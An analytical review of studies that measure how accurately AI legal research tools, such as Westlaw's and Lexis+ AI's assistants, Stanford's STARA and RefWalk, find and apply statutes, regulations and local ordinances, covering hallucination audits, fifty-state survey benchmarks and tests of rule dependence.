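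The table also understates retrieval failures, because it includes them only when the tool then produced something false. It omits cases where the search missed the right section and the tool declined to answer or gave a true but partial answer.

Westlaw's tool also stated rules from reversed or overruled cases in numerous answers without citing those cases, which made the errors harder to catch. Westlaw puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law on at least one point. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and left out any case with a red flag. If so, it removed the links that would have warned readers that the rules were outdated.

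### How the companies responded

Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, so the first version of the audit, published in May 2024, did not include it. Magesh and colleagues tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. In a statement published in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters objected that it never intended this tool for research into primary law, meaning cases, statutes and regulations, and that Westlaw's tool was the right one for that work. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the researchers had quoted a Westlaw executive, Mike Dahn, out of context. Dahn had said on the site's podcast that retrieval cuts hallucinations "to nearly zero", but he was talking about the Westlaw tool, which they had not tested.

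Both objections to the first version were fair. A tool that searches only practice guides often lacks information about a particular case, which explains much of the 62% incomplete rate. But Thomson Reuters had also marketed the guides as a way for lawyers to find accurate answers in all major practice areas, and had refused to let the researchers use Westlaw's tool. The company gave them access after the first version came out. Westlaw's tool answered more questions accurately than Ask Practical Law AI, but it hallucinated in a third of its answers, about twice as often. The "nearly zero" claim was therefore even less accurate for the product Dahn had in mind.

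Thomson Reuters disputed the new result. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), Dahn wrote that internal testing found about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". He also invited customers to compare the company's products with others on the market.

Looser grading of incomplete answers can't explain all of the gap between 90% and 42%. If every incomplete answer counted as accurate, Westlaw's score would rise only to 67%. The rest must come from easier questions, a narrower definition of error, or both. Easier questions are plausible, because Magesh and colleagues chose hard ones, such as points on which courts disagree, and do not present their rates as an estimate for everyday use. Only the vendors know what their customers ask. An internal test without published questions and grades can't establish how accurate Westlaw is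 in everyday use, but 42% may well be an underestimate.

Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, argued that people should talk about "errors" instead of hallucinations and consider how much harm an error does. The audit's grading rules give his argument some support, because any false statement made an answer incorrect, even one that didn't matter to the question. On the ten questions that asked for a case's citation, an answer failed if it left out the court. But most of the errors that Magesh and colleagues print are serious. Several Westlaw answers reported the opposite of a court's decision, including one by the Supreme Court.

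When LexisNexis released a second version of its assistant in 2024, it wrote that it did not promise perfection, only that "all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". That promise is narrower than it first appears, because it covers only whether a link leads to a real document. Lexis+ AI may not have met even this standard, since Magesh and colleagues mention a 2024 report that the tool had cited cases dated 2025.

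### Later versions of the products

The audit's numbers describe products as they were in the spring of 2024. Magesh and colleagues noticed answers changing during testing, particularly those from Lexis+ AI, whose second version they did not test. The journal version of their article, published in 2025, kept the 2024 results. These results show the kinds of errors a current product could make, but they aren't a reliable estimate of how often it makes them.

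The test is harder to repeat than one of a general chatbot. LexisNexis's terms of service forbid automated queries, so a researcher has to paste in every question by hand, and someone with legal training must then read each answer and its sources. Access to products from startups such as Harvey is even more restricted. A company could also correct its product's answers to the published questions without improving the rest of the product, so the researchers held back a random half of their questions and answers when they released the data.

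Magesh and colleagues (2025) welcome vendors' own benchmarks but consider them insufficient. They point to facial recognition, where company-led audits missed serious problems and a US government institute now runs an ongoing test. Legal research has no equivalent test. Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, has since compared legal tools with lawyers, and other researchers have tried Westlaw and Lexis on fifty-state surveys. Neither group reused Magesh and colleagues' questions.

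### What the audit leaves out about regulations

The audit provides little evidence about the rules that an agent would have to check. None of its question types is built on agency regulations or on city or county ordinances. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool can both search regulations, but these results don't show whether they find the right one. Some questions involve statutes, though often through a court's interpretation of them. One, for example, asked whether federal courts can hear private lawsuits under a telephone marketing law.

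The closest these tests come to obscure rules is a set of 20 questions about the local rules of federal trial courts. These rules are short, differ from court to court, and matter mainly to the people who practise there. One question was how many days' notice a party in the Southern District of Indiana must give the other side before serving a certain kind of subpoena. This tests retrieval of an exact local requirement well, but the question already names the court, the type of subpoena and the existence of a notice period, and an agent would have to recognize on its own that there might be a notice period. The main results combine these 20 questions with 50 others about places and times, so they don't show how the tools did on local rules alone.

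The published scores also don't measure recall. An answer counted as hallucinated could still have named the right rule and made a mistake about something else, and an answer counted as correct could have left out relevant law. The graders first labeled true but incomplete answers "partially correct". One example in their instructions is an answer that says California police must generally tell drivers why they stopped them, but doesn't mention the state law that requires it. For the final analysis, Magesh and colleagues merged this label, the only one that recorded missing law, with "correct".

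## Surveys of law across fifty states

A business that operates in several states often needs the answer to the same legal question in each one. Lawyers call a set of these answers a jurisdictional survey, or a fifty-state survey when it covers the whole country. Westlaw and LexisNexis both sell AI tools that produce one in minutes. If experts have already worked out every state's answer, researchers can also use a survey to count the rules a tool omits, which was not possible in Magesh and colleagues' audit.

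### LaborBench

Every US state pays benefits to people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. The programmes follow a common federal model, the Federal Unemployment Tax Act, but differ in many details. Each year, about half a dozen lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend roughly six months compiling a comparison of these laws, which fills some 200 pages of tables. Hariri and Ho turned the 2023 edition into LaborBench, a set of 3,700 questions with answers.

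They turned the column headings into questions and asked them about each state. For example, one table lists the states whose definition of "employer" differs from the federal one, so they asked whether a given state's definition differs. The correct answer was "yes" if the state appeared in the table and "no" if it didn't. Any state that the lawyers had overlooked was therefore wrongly marked "no", which later proved important.

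Hariri and Ho used only the yes-or-no questions, which a program can grade. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 closed-book. For the tests with retrieval, they added Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Meta's Llama 3.1. The table gives the averages.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 54% | 45% | 52% | 0.48 |
| With retrieval | 66% | 57% | 81% | 0.67 |

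Retrieval raised the average F1 score by 0.18, and the best single combination of search method and model reached 0.69. Gemini gained the most. Without retrieval, it had answered "no" to almost everything and found only 11% of the rules. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3 had answered "yes" far more often, and retrieval improved their scores by only about 0.12 each.

Recall rose much more than precision when the models were given the statutes. They found more rules but still mistook related passages for the rule in question. Colorado, like the federal act, counts a firm as an employer if it had a worker on 20 days, each in a different week. Gemini read Colorado's threshold as 20 days and the federal one as 20 weeks, which made two nearly identical rules look different.

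The researchers also checked 30 answers by hand. The search had returned the right section among its five results 93% of the time, but the models cited the right section in only 73% of the answers. Even when the citation was right, the answer was right only 79% of the time. The sample is small, but it suggests that more of the errors came from reading the law than from searching for it. The search was easy, though, because Hariri and Ho had already separated each state's unemployment law from the rest of its code.

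In almost a fifth of the questions, the model judged none of the five sections relevant. When a rule did exist in those cases, the model reported it only 12% of the time, which is unsurprising because its instructions suggested answering "no" if nothing looked relevant. The 12% figure doesn't show how often the model was wrong to judge that nothing was relevant, which an agent would most need to know.

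With retrieval, F1 ranged from 0.52 for Virginia to 0.81 for Arkansas. Retrieval tended to raise scores more for less populous states (the correlation with population was −0.40). It raised Idaho's score by 0.30 and California's by only 0.05. This fits the prominence effect, since a model that can already answer some questions about California's law without retrieval has less to gain from the retrieved text. Hariri and Ho tested 2,970 other characteristics of the states and found none that reliably predicted the gain.

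Three of the five models were their makers' small, cheap versions at the time. A 2026 model would probably misread fewer sections, so 0.69 likely understates what the same method could achieve now.

### How STARA reads a legal code

Giving a model five sections works for a question with one answer in one place, but not for a survey, where the relevant provisions may number in the hundreds and sit anywhere in the code. *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford system built for surveys, the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), which gives a language model every provision that might be relevant.

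STARA first parses the code, splitting it into its smallest numbered units and recording how they nest. One section of federal immigration law, 8 U.S.C. 1154, has eight nested levels. It then merges or splits the units into pieces of about 1,000 words, because the researchers found that models struggled with pieces shorter than 100 words or longer than 2,000.

Next, STARA attaches the context each piece needs. A paragraph of 22 U.S.C. 9682 reads, in part, "Any efficiencies or cost savings achieved" through the transfer of agencies to "the Corporation". On its own, this fragment imposes no duty. STARA adds the headings above it, the definition of the Corporation (a federal development finance agency) and the opening words of the sentence, which require the President to send Congress a reorganisation plan covering the listed items. When the researchers gave the same paragraph to a general-purpose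 RAG system, it supplied only the neighbouring text. STARA also attaches definitions from further away. Section 41.4 of San Francisco's Administrative Code defines terms for the whole of chapter 41, so STARA attaches those definitions to every provision in the chapter that uses them.

The user then describes what to look for, and a language model expands the description into a detailed checklist. To save computing time, STARA filters the code by keyword pattern. One filter from a later test kept a provision only if it contained both a general term, such as "unemployment" or "benefit", and a specific one, such as "alcohol" or "intoxicat", which matches both "intoxicated" and "intoxication". Users can turn the filter off and search the whole code.

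Finally, a language model (Meta's Llama 3.3 in this study) reads each remaining provision with its context and classifies it separately as relevant or not. It also outputs reasons for the classification and extracts details such as the penalty. It can report any number of provisions.

### Counting federal crimes

Surani and colleagues tested STARA on the task of counting federal crimes. The Justice Department began such a count in 1982, but after two years its lawyers could offer only an estimate of about 3,000. In 2019 researchers at two think tanks, the Heritage Foundation and the Mercatus Center, searched the United States Code for phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned" and listed 1,469 provisions. STARA found 1,983, including 99.8% of those already known. An earlier version of the paper gave 2,305 because it counted some sections more than once. STARA's total is the number of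 sections that define crimes, and one section can define several, so it doesn't contradict the Justice Department's estimate.

The 98% precision figure comes from a random sample of 50 of STARA's results. At that rate, about 40 of the 1,983 results would be wrong, probably nearly all of them among the 514 new discoveries. But with a sample this small, the true precision could be as low as 89%, which would leave only about 300 genuine discoveries.

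The researchers gave the same task to Westlaw's survey tool and to Google's and OpenAI's "Deep Research" agents, which search the web and write long reports. They ran each tool three times and kept the run that found the most known crimes.

| System | Provisions found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARA | 1,983 | 98% | 99.8% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 282 | 89% | 14% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 84 | 88% | 4% |
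| Westlaw AI Jurisdictional Surveys | 113 | 42% | 7% |

These early 2025 products were not designed to list 2,000 provisions, but the test shows what happens when an agent decides for itself that it has searched enough. The two Deep Research agents' lists were mostly right, so a reader who checked every item would have found little sign that at least 85% of the known crimes were missing. Westlaw's tool also listed 121 sections that do not exist. Curran and colleagues had found that models almost never invent statutes when they give advice on a single problem, so asking for a long list may have caused this.

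Surani and colleagues also removed parts of STARA to see what each contributed. Given only the raw text and basic instructions, it still found 99% of the known crimes, but only 58% of what it flagged was a crime. Better instructions and the attached context raised that share to 98%. This suggests that STARA's high recall comes mainly from reading every candidate, a method any developer could copy, while the better instructions and context remove false alarms. The researchers suspect that recall was high partly because crimes are easy to spot, and that other kinds of provision would be harder to find.

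Describing the crimes correctly was also harder than finding them. In a sample of 50, the full system completely and correctly described the forbidden conduct and its penalty 76% of the time, compared with 28% using the raw text.

The 99.8% recall may be too high. The 2019 list came from a search for set phrases, and STARA's filter looks for keywords, so both may have missed the same oddly worded crimes, as Surani and colleagues acknowledge. STARA also searched only the United States Code, so the result excludes crimes defined in federal regulations.

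### The commercial tools on LaborBench

Afane and colleagues tested STARA, Westlaw's survey tool and the survey tool in Lexis+ AI on 1,647 yes-or-no questions from LaborBench. The questions were of 40 types, such as who qualifies for benefits and how states calculate them. The first row of the table shows results for a system that always answers "yes", and the second shows Hariri and Ho's RAG result.

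| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |
| RAG | 66% | 57% | 81% | 0.67 |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% | 0.64 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% | 0.41 |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% | 0.81 |
| STARA, corrected | 92% | 94% | 89% | 0.91 |

Afane and colleagues label the RAG comparison row as the best performer from Hariri and Ho's earlier study, but its figures match the average of that study's systems. The best system scored 0.69.

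The paper's text gives the F1 of the always-"yes" system as 73%, while its table gives 0.67, and neither figure fits its other results. Westlaw's tool raised 596 false alarms at a precision of 50%, so it must have answered "yes" correctly about 596 times. If that was 91% of the real rules, there were about 655 of them, or 40% of the questions, and always answering "yes" would score about 0.57. Westlaw's tool did slightly better than that, though the paper concludes that it did worse than always answering "yes". The closed-book model's score in its best state, Mississippi, was about level with the 0.57 baseline.

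The two commercial tools failed in opposite ways. Westlaw's tool answered "yes" to about 70% of the questions. When asked which states offer an alternative way of counting a claimant's past wages (an alternative base period), it named 49 states. These included 37 of the 38 on the DOL's list, but a user would have had to check all 49 to find them. Lexis+ AI answered "yes" to only about a fifth of the questions and missed 71% of the rules. More than a third of its "no" answers were wrong, so a "no" would have been of very little use in a legality check.

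Some of Westlaw's false alarms included invented details. It reported that Tennessee employers can lower their unemployment tax rate by making voluntary contributions within 120 days of the start of the rate year, and that these payments are normally non-refundable. The section it cited mentions neither voluntary contributions nor a deadline.

### A worked example: deducting food-stamp debts

SNAP, the federal programme formerly called food stamps, sometimes pays a household more than it should. One LaborBench question is whether a state can recover the excess by deducting it from the recipient's unemployment benefits. Such a deduction requires a law that connects the two programmes.

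Section 25-11-14 of the Alabama code makes claimants disclose such debts and lets the state withhold the money. STARA answered "yes" and cited this section. Westlaw's tool also answered "yes" but added irrelevant provisions. Lexis+ AI left Alabama off its list.

Alaska has no law allowing deductions from unemployment benefits to repay food stamps, but Westlaw's tool said it did and cited four provisions. One allows deductions from unemployment benefits for child support, another covers arrangements with other states, a third lets the state recover unemployment benefits that it overpaid, and the fourth lets the food-stamp agency collect its own debts. Each deals with only part of the question. A search for similar wording would find all four, and only a careful reading would rule them out.

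Across all the states, Westlaw's tool gave 21 "yes" answers that the DOL tables did not support, and only one of them was correct. STARA gave two such answers, for West Virginia and Michigan. West Virginia law does allow the deduction, and the DOL lawyers had missed it. In Michigan, STARA found a section that lets the state share information with the US Department of Agriculture and misread it as a power to deduct.

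Lexis+ AI named only Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont. Afane and colleagues count all three as correct because the DOL lists them. For New Hampshire, however, the tool cited a law about self-employment programmes, with a note that the law did not explicitly address food-stamp debts. Yes-or-no grading still gave it full credit for New Hampshire, although it had not found the rule.

### Different answers to the same question

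Lexis+ AI can survey all the states at once or up to three that the user selects. Afane and colleagues compared the two modes on 24 questions about whether states exclude elected officials, members of the National Guard or policymaking staff from unemployment insurance. Accuracy was 66% in the full survey and 83% in the three-state mode. Half of the answers differed between the two modes, and on the National Guard question only one answer in eight stayed the same.

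Of the 12 answers that changed, eight went from "no" in the full survey to "yes" in the smaller one, and four went from "yes" to "no". Afane and colleagues do not explain the changes, and LexisNexis does not disclose how the product works. The full survey may retrieve or read less law for each state, which would also fit the tool's low recall across the benchmark. But because four answers changed in the other direction, some of the variation may be random. Separating the two causes would require repeating the same questions in the same mode.

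Either cause is a problem for an agent, because the tool's answer on whether a rule exists would depend on how many states the agent asked about. The agent could guard against this with little effort by asking the same question in several ways and investigating any disagreement. That wouldn't have helped with Westlaw's tool, which answered "yes" to all 24 questions in both modes and was wrong on seven.

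### What the government lawyers missed

On 181 questions, STARA answered "yes" where the DOL tables implied "no". Afane and colleagues read the statutes behind all 181 answers and concluded that STARA was right on 135. It made reasoning errors on another 44, many involving old provisions that remain in the code but no longer apply. On the other two, it cited the law of the wrong state.

Most of the missed provisions concerned a few topics, the largest being when a state lets someone keep benefits it paid by mistake. For California, the DOL tables listed only financial hardship as a reason. Section 1375 of the state's Unemployment Insurance Code also protects people who were not at fault if making them repay would be unfair, and allows a waiver when an employer induced the overpayment. On 31 questions, the tables missed nine provisions that STARA found in Michigan and none in Arizona or Kentucky.

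Afane and colleagues suggest several reasons, which are also obstacles for software. States use different words for the same idea, some put the key language in a definition or a cross-reference, and a keyword search fails when the phrasing is unusual.

Counting the 135 as correct raises STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92% and its precision from 76% to 94%. It also means that the lawyers, despite six months of work, missed about one in six provisions of the kind LaborBench asks about. Their tables contained roughly 655 such provisions and omitted these 135.

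The lawyers and STARA may both have missed some provisions. STARA found 87% of the provisions that the lawyers had listed. If it found the same share of those they had overlooked, the 135 it found came from a total of about 155, and neither found the other 20 or so. The number that both missed is probably higher, because provisions with unusual wording are hard for both to find. Afane and colleagues did not systematically recheck questions where STARA and the DOL agreed that no provision existed, so the corrected recall of 89% is probably slightly too high.

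Some of the 135 also depend on judgement. For example, Afane and colleagues count Minnesota as a state that the DOL missed on self-employment assistance because it runs a programme they consider equivalent, but a DOL lawyer might disagree.

### How far to trust the comparison

People who had helped build STARA co-wrote this study, and they decided which of STARA's apparent errors were actually the DOL's errors. They did the full check only for STARA, because the commercial tools had produced longer answers and Westlaw's had produced far more errors. STARA's 92% therefore can't fairly be compared with the commercial tools' 58% and 64%, in which correct answers are still marked wrong wherever the DOL tables have a gap.

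The ranking still holds. Even if Westlaw's tool had answered "yes" on all 135 corrected questions, its accuracy would have risen only to about 66%. Lexis+ AI had fewer than 100 apparent false alarms, so corrections could have raised its accuracy even less. In the samples that Afane and colleagues checked, 5 of 47 apparent false alarms from Westlaw's tool were correct, compared with 3 of 8 for Lexis+ AI and 7 of 9 for STARA.

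The conditions favoured STARA in other ways. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters per query, while the other two received each question's full explanation. For a question about farm workers, that explanation ran to over 1,500 characters and defined farms, farm work and the federal thresholds. Westlaw's tool received only the thresholds. The limit is a real weakness of the product, but it means the results also depend partly on how well the researchers shortened the questions. In one printed example, the query for Westlaw's tool asks about gross misconduct and previous employers, while the query for the others asks about drug and alcohol rules. This may only be a mix-up in the paper, but if the researchers sent that query, the tool had no chance of answering correctly.

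STARA also had keyword filters written for these 40 types of question, and it searched only provisions on unemployment insurance. The commercial tools had to find the right part of each code, and often cited laws on employment discrimination or workers' compensation instead. Afane and colleagues report that STARA still found the right statutes when they ran it on complete codes, but the scores in the table come from the narrower search.

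The filters also caused some misses. STARA missed 69 provisions, 24 of them on two questions where states phrase the rule in very different ways. An agent checking an unfamiliar act would have even more trouble, because it couldn't write a good filter for a rule that was new to it.

STARA searched only statutes, so it missed rules that states set by regulation or agency policy. Afane and colleagues argue that these misses come from the choice of documents, not from faulty reasoning. That is a fair judgement of the software, but an agent relying on it would still miss those rules.

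All of these results come from one field of law, in which every state has to address the same minimum set of issues, and each question names the rule to look for. Vals AI's comparison of legal tools with lawyers included only one fifty-state question, so it does not help check these figures.

### Housing law, where the words don't match

A benchmark on eviction law, presented in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025), is closer to the searches an agent would run. The researchers built it from a database of the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States. Legally trained researchers and students had answered questions about housing law in each jurisdiction and recorded the statutes behind their answers. Zheng and colleagues turned these into 6,853 yes-or-no questions covering more than 50 states and territories. A system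 has to find the supporting statutes among about 1.8 million passages of state law on every subject.

Finding the right statute is difficult because questions and statutes use different words. A tenant might ask whether a landlord can change the locks, while the statute refers to excluding an occupant from the premises. Zheng and colleagues measured the overlap in wording between each question and the passage that answers it. The average score was 0.09, compared with about 0.27 in standard search tests and in two existing legal tests. As a result, BM25, a common search method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, did poorly.

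The results improved when a language model reasoned about the question before the search. The model writes out the legal issues the question raises, and the system adds this text to the query so that it contains words a statute might use. This step might have helped Ask Practical Law AI with the question about the plane crash.

The answer key has gaps here too. The statute collection comes from Justia, a free legal website with incomplete coverage of state law. Zheng and colleagues also left 9,297 questions out of the search test because they could not match the answers to a statute.

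### City and county ordinances

Researchers have tested local law far less than state law. In one test, Surani and colleagues used STARA to search San Francisco's municipal code and its 15,833 city resolutions, nearly 16 million words in total. The city wanted a list of all its commissions, boards, task forces and similar bodies, which several official efforts had failed to complete. STARA found all 111 known bodies and 33 more, and 94% of a sample of its results were correct.

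Two city employees who searched part of the city's code by hand for about two hours found 21 and 30 of the 35 known bodies in it. The model's search took 20 minutes and cost $0.86 in computing, so an agent could afford to have a model search a city's whole code before an unfamiliar act.

However, the test was about finding bodies that the city had created, not conduct that it had prohibited. San Francisco also has a large, well-organised code, and its city attorney's office helped to define the search. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from RegLab, the Stanford group behind STARA, lists the United States Code, the federal regulations and the statutes of all 50 states among the codes that the system now covers, but San Francisco's is the only local one. Surani and colleagues report that Westlaw and LexisNexis do not routinely carry local codes, so those services' survey tools probably can't search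 most of them either.

LOCUS, Peskoff and colleagues' collection of local codes, could allow wider tests. They kept about 7,000 documents out of the public release, partly so that AI companies can't train on them before anyone uses them as a test. The public version has at most one code for each county, the longer of the county's own code and its largest city's, so an agent relying on it would not find a smaller town's rules.

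Building the collection did produce some indirect evidence on whether models can recognise a local rule. Peskoff and colleagues had a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 nano, sort passages by function, such as rules, enforcement powers and procedures. They then gave the hardest 5.5% of passages to the much larger GPT-5.4, which agreed with only 60% of the labels and often reclassified a supposed rule as procedure or enforcement. An agent that looked only for rules could therefore miss a requirement, since a passage on how to apply for a licence is often the clearest sign that the city requires one. No lawyers have checked the labels, so the disagreement shows that the task is hard but not which model was right.

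*Supporting Energy Policy Research with Large Language Models* (2024) tested how well a model could read local ordinances on wind power. These set, for example, how far a turbine must stand from other structures, as a fixed distance or a multiple of its height. The model worked from the ordinance's text and followed a decision tree of short questions, so the test didn't cover finding the ordinance. It did poorly at reproducing long passages faithfully, and the researchers mostly fixed this by having it extract small pieces and checking them against the original. They considered the remaining errors minor for studies of national energy policy, but still advised developers to have licensed attorneys check that a project follows local law.

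## Finding and applying regulations from the text

Most LaborBench questions ask about a single rule. Regulations often can't be read one rule at a time, because a provision that looks complete can depend on a definition, exception or condition elsewhere. Several recent tests give the system a full set of regulations, or even the exact provision it needs, and measure how well it finds and applies the relevant rules.

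### Why regulations are hard to search

Suppose a hospital wants to share patient records with an outside researcher. The main federal rules, which carry out a 1996 law known as HIPAA, are in title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Section 164.502 forbids the disclosure except in certain cases, and it identifies several of these only by the number of another section. One of those sections, 164.508, allows disclosure with the patient's written authorisation. Another, 164.512, allows some research without it, for example when a review board has waived the requirement. Section 160.103 defines the organisations and information the rules cover.

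A search for passages that resemble the hospital's question would probably find the research exception but could easily miss the definitions. If the records fall outside those definitions, the other sections don't apply.

*Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) chose the Code as a hard test for search software because it nests seven levels deep, from titles down to paragraphs, and its sections constantly cite each other with phrases such as "pursuant to 261.14(a)(4)". Ordinary RAG matches passages to the question by their wording, so it doesn't use these citations. STARA partly solves this problem by attaching to each provision the definitions that govern it.

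### RegOps-Bench

Ju and Lee (2026) built a test around this difficulty, called RegOps-Bench, in *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering*. It contains 12 Korean documents with 718 articles, and most of the documents are about government research funding. They include acts of parliament, decrees, ministry rules, notices and a manual for practitioners. Three are decoys that use similar language but don't govern any of the questions. Of the 231 questions, 56 come from a funding agency's official list of frequently asked questions, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the other 175 from those. Answering a question requires 3.65 articles on average, and about six for questions in the hardest group.

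In one question, an institution running a project with an overseas partner asks whether it needs permission to depart from its spending plan, and whether it also needs permission if exchange rates leave it short. Article 28 of the spending standards closely resembles the question because it covers joint research with foreign partners. It requires approval from the head of the responsible government agency and cites Article 73, a general list of changes that need prior approval. Item 8 of that list covers international research funds but excludes changes caused only by exchange rates. The institution therefore needs approval for the change of plan but not for the currency shortfall.

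Ju and Lee's answer key requires both Article 28 and Article 73. However, their system's answer attributes the exchange-rate exception to each of them, so a system that found only one might still have answered correctly.

Another question depends more on citations. An institution asks how large a performance bonus it can pay from its surplus for indirect costs. Article 51 covers bonuses at universities but contains no figure. It applies Article 43, which was written for government-funded institutes and caps bonuses at 10% of the institution's indirect costs for the year. Article 59 does the same for other non-profit organisations, while Article 69 caps a company's bonuses at 10% of the indirect costs of the particular project. The question doesn't give the type of institution, so a full answer needs all four articles. A university that found only Article 69 would calculate its cap from the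 wrong costs.

### Following the citations

Ju and Lee use "closure" for the complete set of provisions that an answer needs. Citation-closure retrieval tries to assemble this set by following references between provisions, in addition to finding passages that resemble the question. Their system, RefWalk, works as follows:

1. Before any questions arrive, software maps the citations between articles by recognising stock phrases such as "as prescribed by the Presidential Decree".
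2. A language model reduces the question to a topic and its conditions, such as who is acting, when, and how much money is involved.
3. An embedding search finds 50 candidate articles. RefWalk then adds articles linked by citation to the best ten, with a lower score because they are indirect evidence.
4. Another model ranks the candidates against three versions of the question: the original wording, the topic and conditions alone, and the two together. Each article keeps its best rank, so a general approval clause can score well even if it shares few words with the question.
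5. The answering model writes each claim under the article that supports it, instead of writing prose and adding citations at the end.

The table compares RefWalk with ordinary RAG. The last three rows also depend on the answering model, Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model from 2026 that anyone can download and run.

| Measure | Ordinary RAG | RefWalk |
|---|---|---|
| Needed articles among the top ten results | 57.9% | 63.8% |
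| Questions with every needed article in the top ten | 39.0% | 45.9% |
| Precision of the answer's citations | 52.3% | 68.0% |
| Recall of the answer's citations | 50.6% | 53.6% |
| F1 of the answer's citations | 46.7% | 54.9% |

RefWalk found every needed article for about 16 more questions than ordinary RAG did, a modest gain. Adding the citation map to ordinary RAG raised the share of needed articles found by only 2.7 percentage points, and the other steps produced the rest of the improvement. RefWalk's search succeeded on 90% of questions that need a single article. On the 57 hardest questions, which combine conditions with features such as references to other documents, it found every needed article for only 6, compared with 3 for a plain embedding search.

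These scores probably understate both systems' performance, because the answer key includes too many articles. Ju and Lee generated it largely from fixed rules, such as adding Article 73 to any question about exceptions. Four practitioners then checked 60 questions. At least two of them agreed that the key included an unnecessary article in 12 questions, but no two agreed that an article was missing from any question.

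RefWalk's answer format also trades recall for precision. When Ju and Lee kept its search but let the model write freely, citation recall rose to 56.3% and precision fell to 57.0%. They prefer the stricter format because they consider a false citation far more dangerous than a missed one. That makes sense for a compliance officer who will quote the rule to someone else. A legality check depends more on recall, so it would do better with RefWalk's search and the freer format.

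An agent could also read everything instead of searching. The whole RegOps-Bench collection is about 478,000 tokens, which some current models can take in at once. It isn't clear that this would work better. *Automated Call for Action* (2026) cites a test on US environmental impact statements in which retrieved passages led to better answers than full documents. The Code of Federal Regulations is also far too long for any model to read at once.

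### US health privacy and financial rules

Ju and Lee also tested RefWalk on 100 questions about the HIPAA rules. Ordinary RAG found 94% of the needed provisions, the same as a plain keyword search, but the answers were less reliable. A language model compared each claim in an answer with a reference answer, giving half credit to claims that left out a condition, an exception or a number. With Qwen3.6-35B, RefWalk had higher F1 scores than ordinary RAG for both claims (74% against 62%) and citations (85% against 74%).

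Part of RefWalk's advantage probably comes from its instructions. For HIPAA, these were to cite one rule by default and not to look for exceptions outside the cited text, which suits a test where most questions depend on one rule. They would work badly for the hospital's question about research, where the exception is in a different section from the prohibition. HIPAA is also among the best-known federal regulations, so models would probably do worse on more obscure ones. The results don't show what the strongest models can do, though the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B scored nearly as well as the 35B model.

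*NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai law, covers 17 fields, including securities and finance. In that field, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 8.25, while Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small models, scored 4.62. Eight models from 2026, including these two, all scored lower on tax than on securities. A single score for each field can't show whether a model failed to find the rule or misapplied it.

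Specialised training may matter as much as size. *FinGuard* (2026) reports that a small model trained on 3,120 Chinese financial regulatory documents detected violations better than much larger general models. The test came from the same documents as the training data, which gave the small model an advantage. However, the method also worked on individual institutions' policies that the model hadn't seen.

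Automated grading also adds uncertainty. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026), a test on Mexican federal and financial rules, used a Claude model as its main judge, and four of the eleven systems in its main comparison were also Claude models. To reduce the risk of bias, it also used two judge models from other companies.

### Whether the verdict depends on the rule

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model used the rule it was given. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) gave five models a rule and a scenario and asked whether the scenario complied. They also changed the rule to see whether the model's answer changed. The cases covered 20 areas, including European data protection law, HIPAA, money laundering rules and the policies of sites such as Reddit, with up to 200 cases in each.

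The researchers then left the scenario unchanged but deleted the rule, replaced it with one from an unrelated area, or negated it by changing "must" and "shall" to "must not" and "shall not". The first three columns of figures show how often the verdict changed.

| Model | Rule deleted | Rule swapped | Rule negated | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
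| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 90.9% | 87.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 51.1% | 50.0% |

Most areas had equal numbers of compliant and non-compliant cases, so a model that relied entirely on the rule should have dropped to about 50% accuracy without it. The four general-purpose models lost at most 3.4 points, and two improved slightly, so most of their correct verdicts must not have depended on the rule. The models may have memorized the law, since much of it is well known. The scenarios may also have revealed the answer, because the dataset takes its labels from enforcement records and descriptions of misconduct often make the wrongdoing obvious.

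The results for negated rules are the most worrying for a legality check. A rule that a company must not protect its customers' data should reverse many verdicts, but the models changed their answers in only 6% to 14% of these cases. Unusual local ordinances present a similar problem, because a model that relies on what rules usually require can reach the wrong verdict even when it is given the right text.

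Sadhu and colleagues also looked separately at the cases that a model got right with the rule and wrong without it. Each general-purpose model had between 94 and 187 such cases, out of nearly 4,000. Replacing the rule with an unrelated one changed 73% to 78% of the verdicts in this group, so the models do sometimes use the text. Much of that figure is due to how the cases were selected, because an unrelated rule is little better than no rule, and the models had already got these cases wrong without the rule. Negating the rule changed only 33% to 52% of the verdicts, although that estimate is based on a few dozen cases per model.

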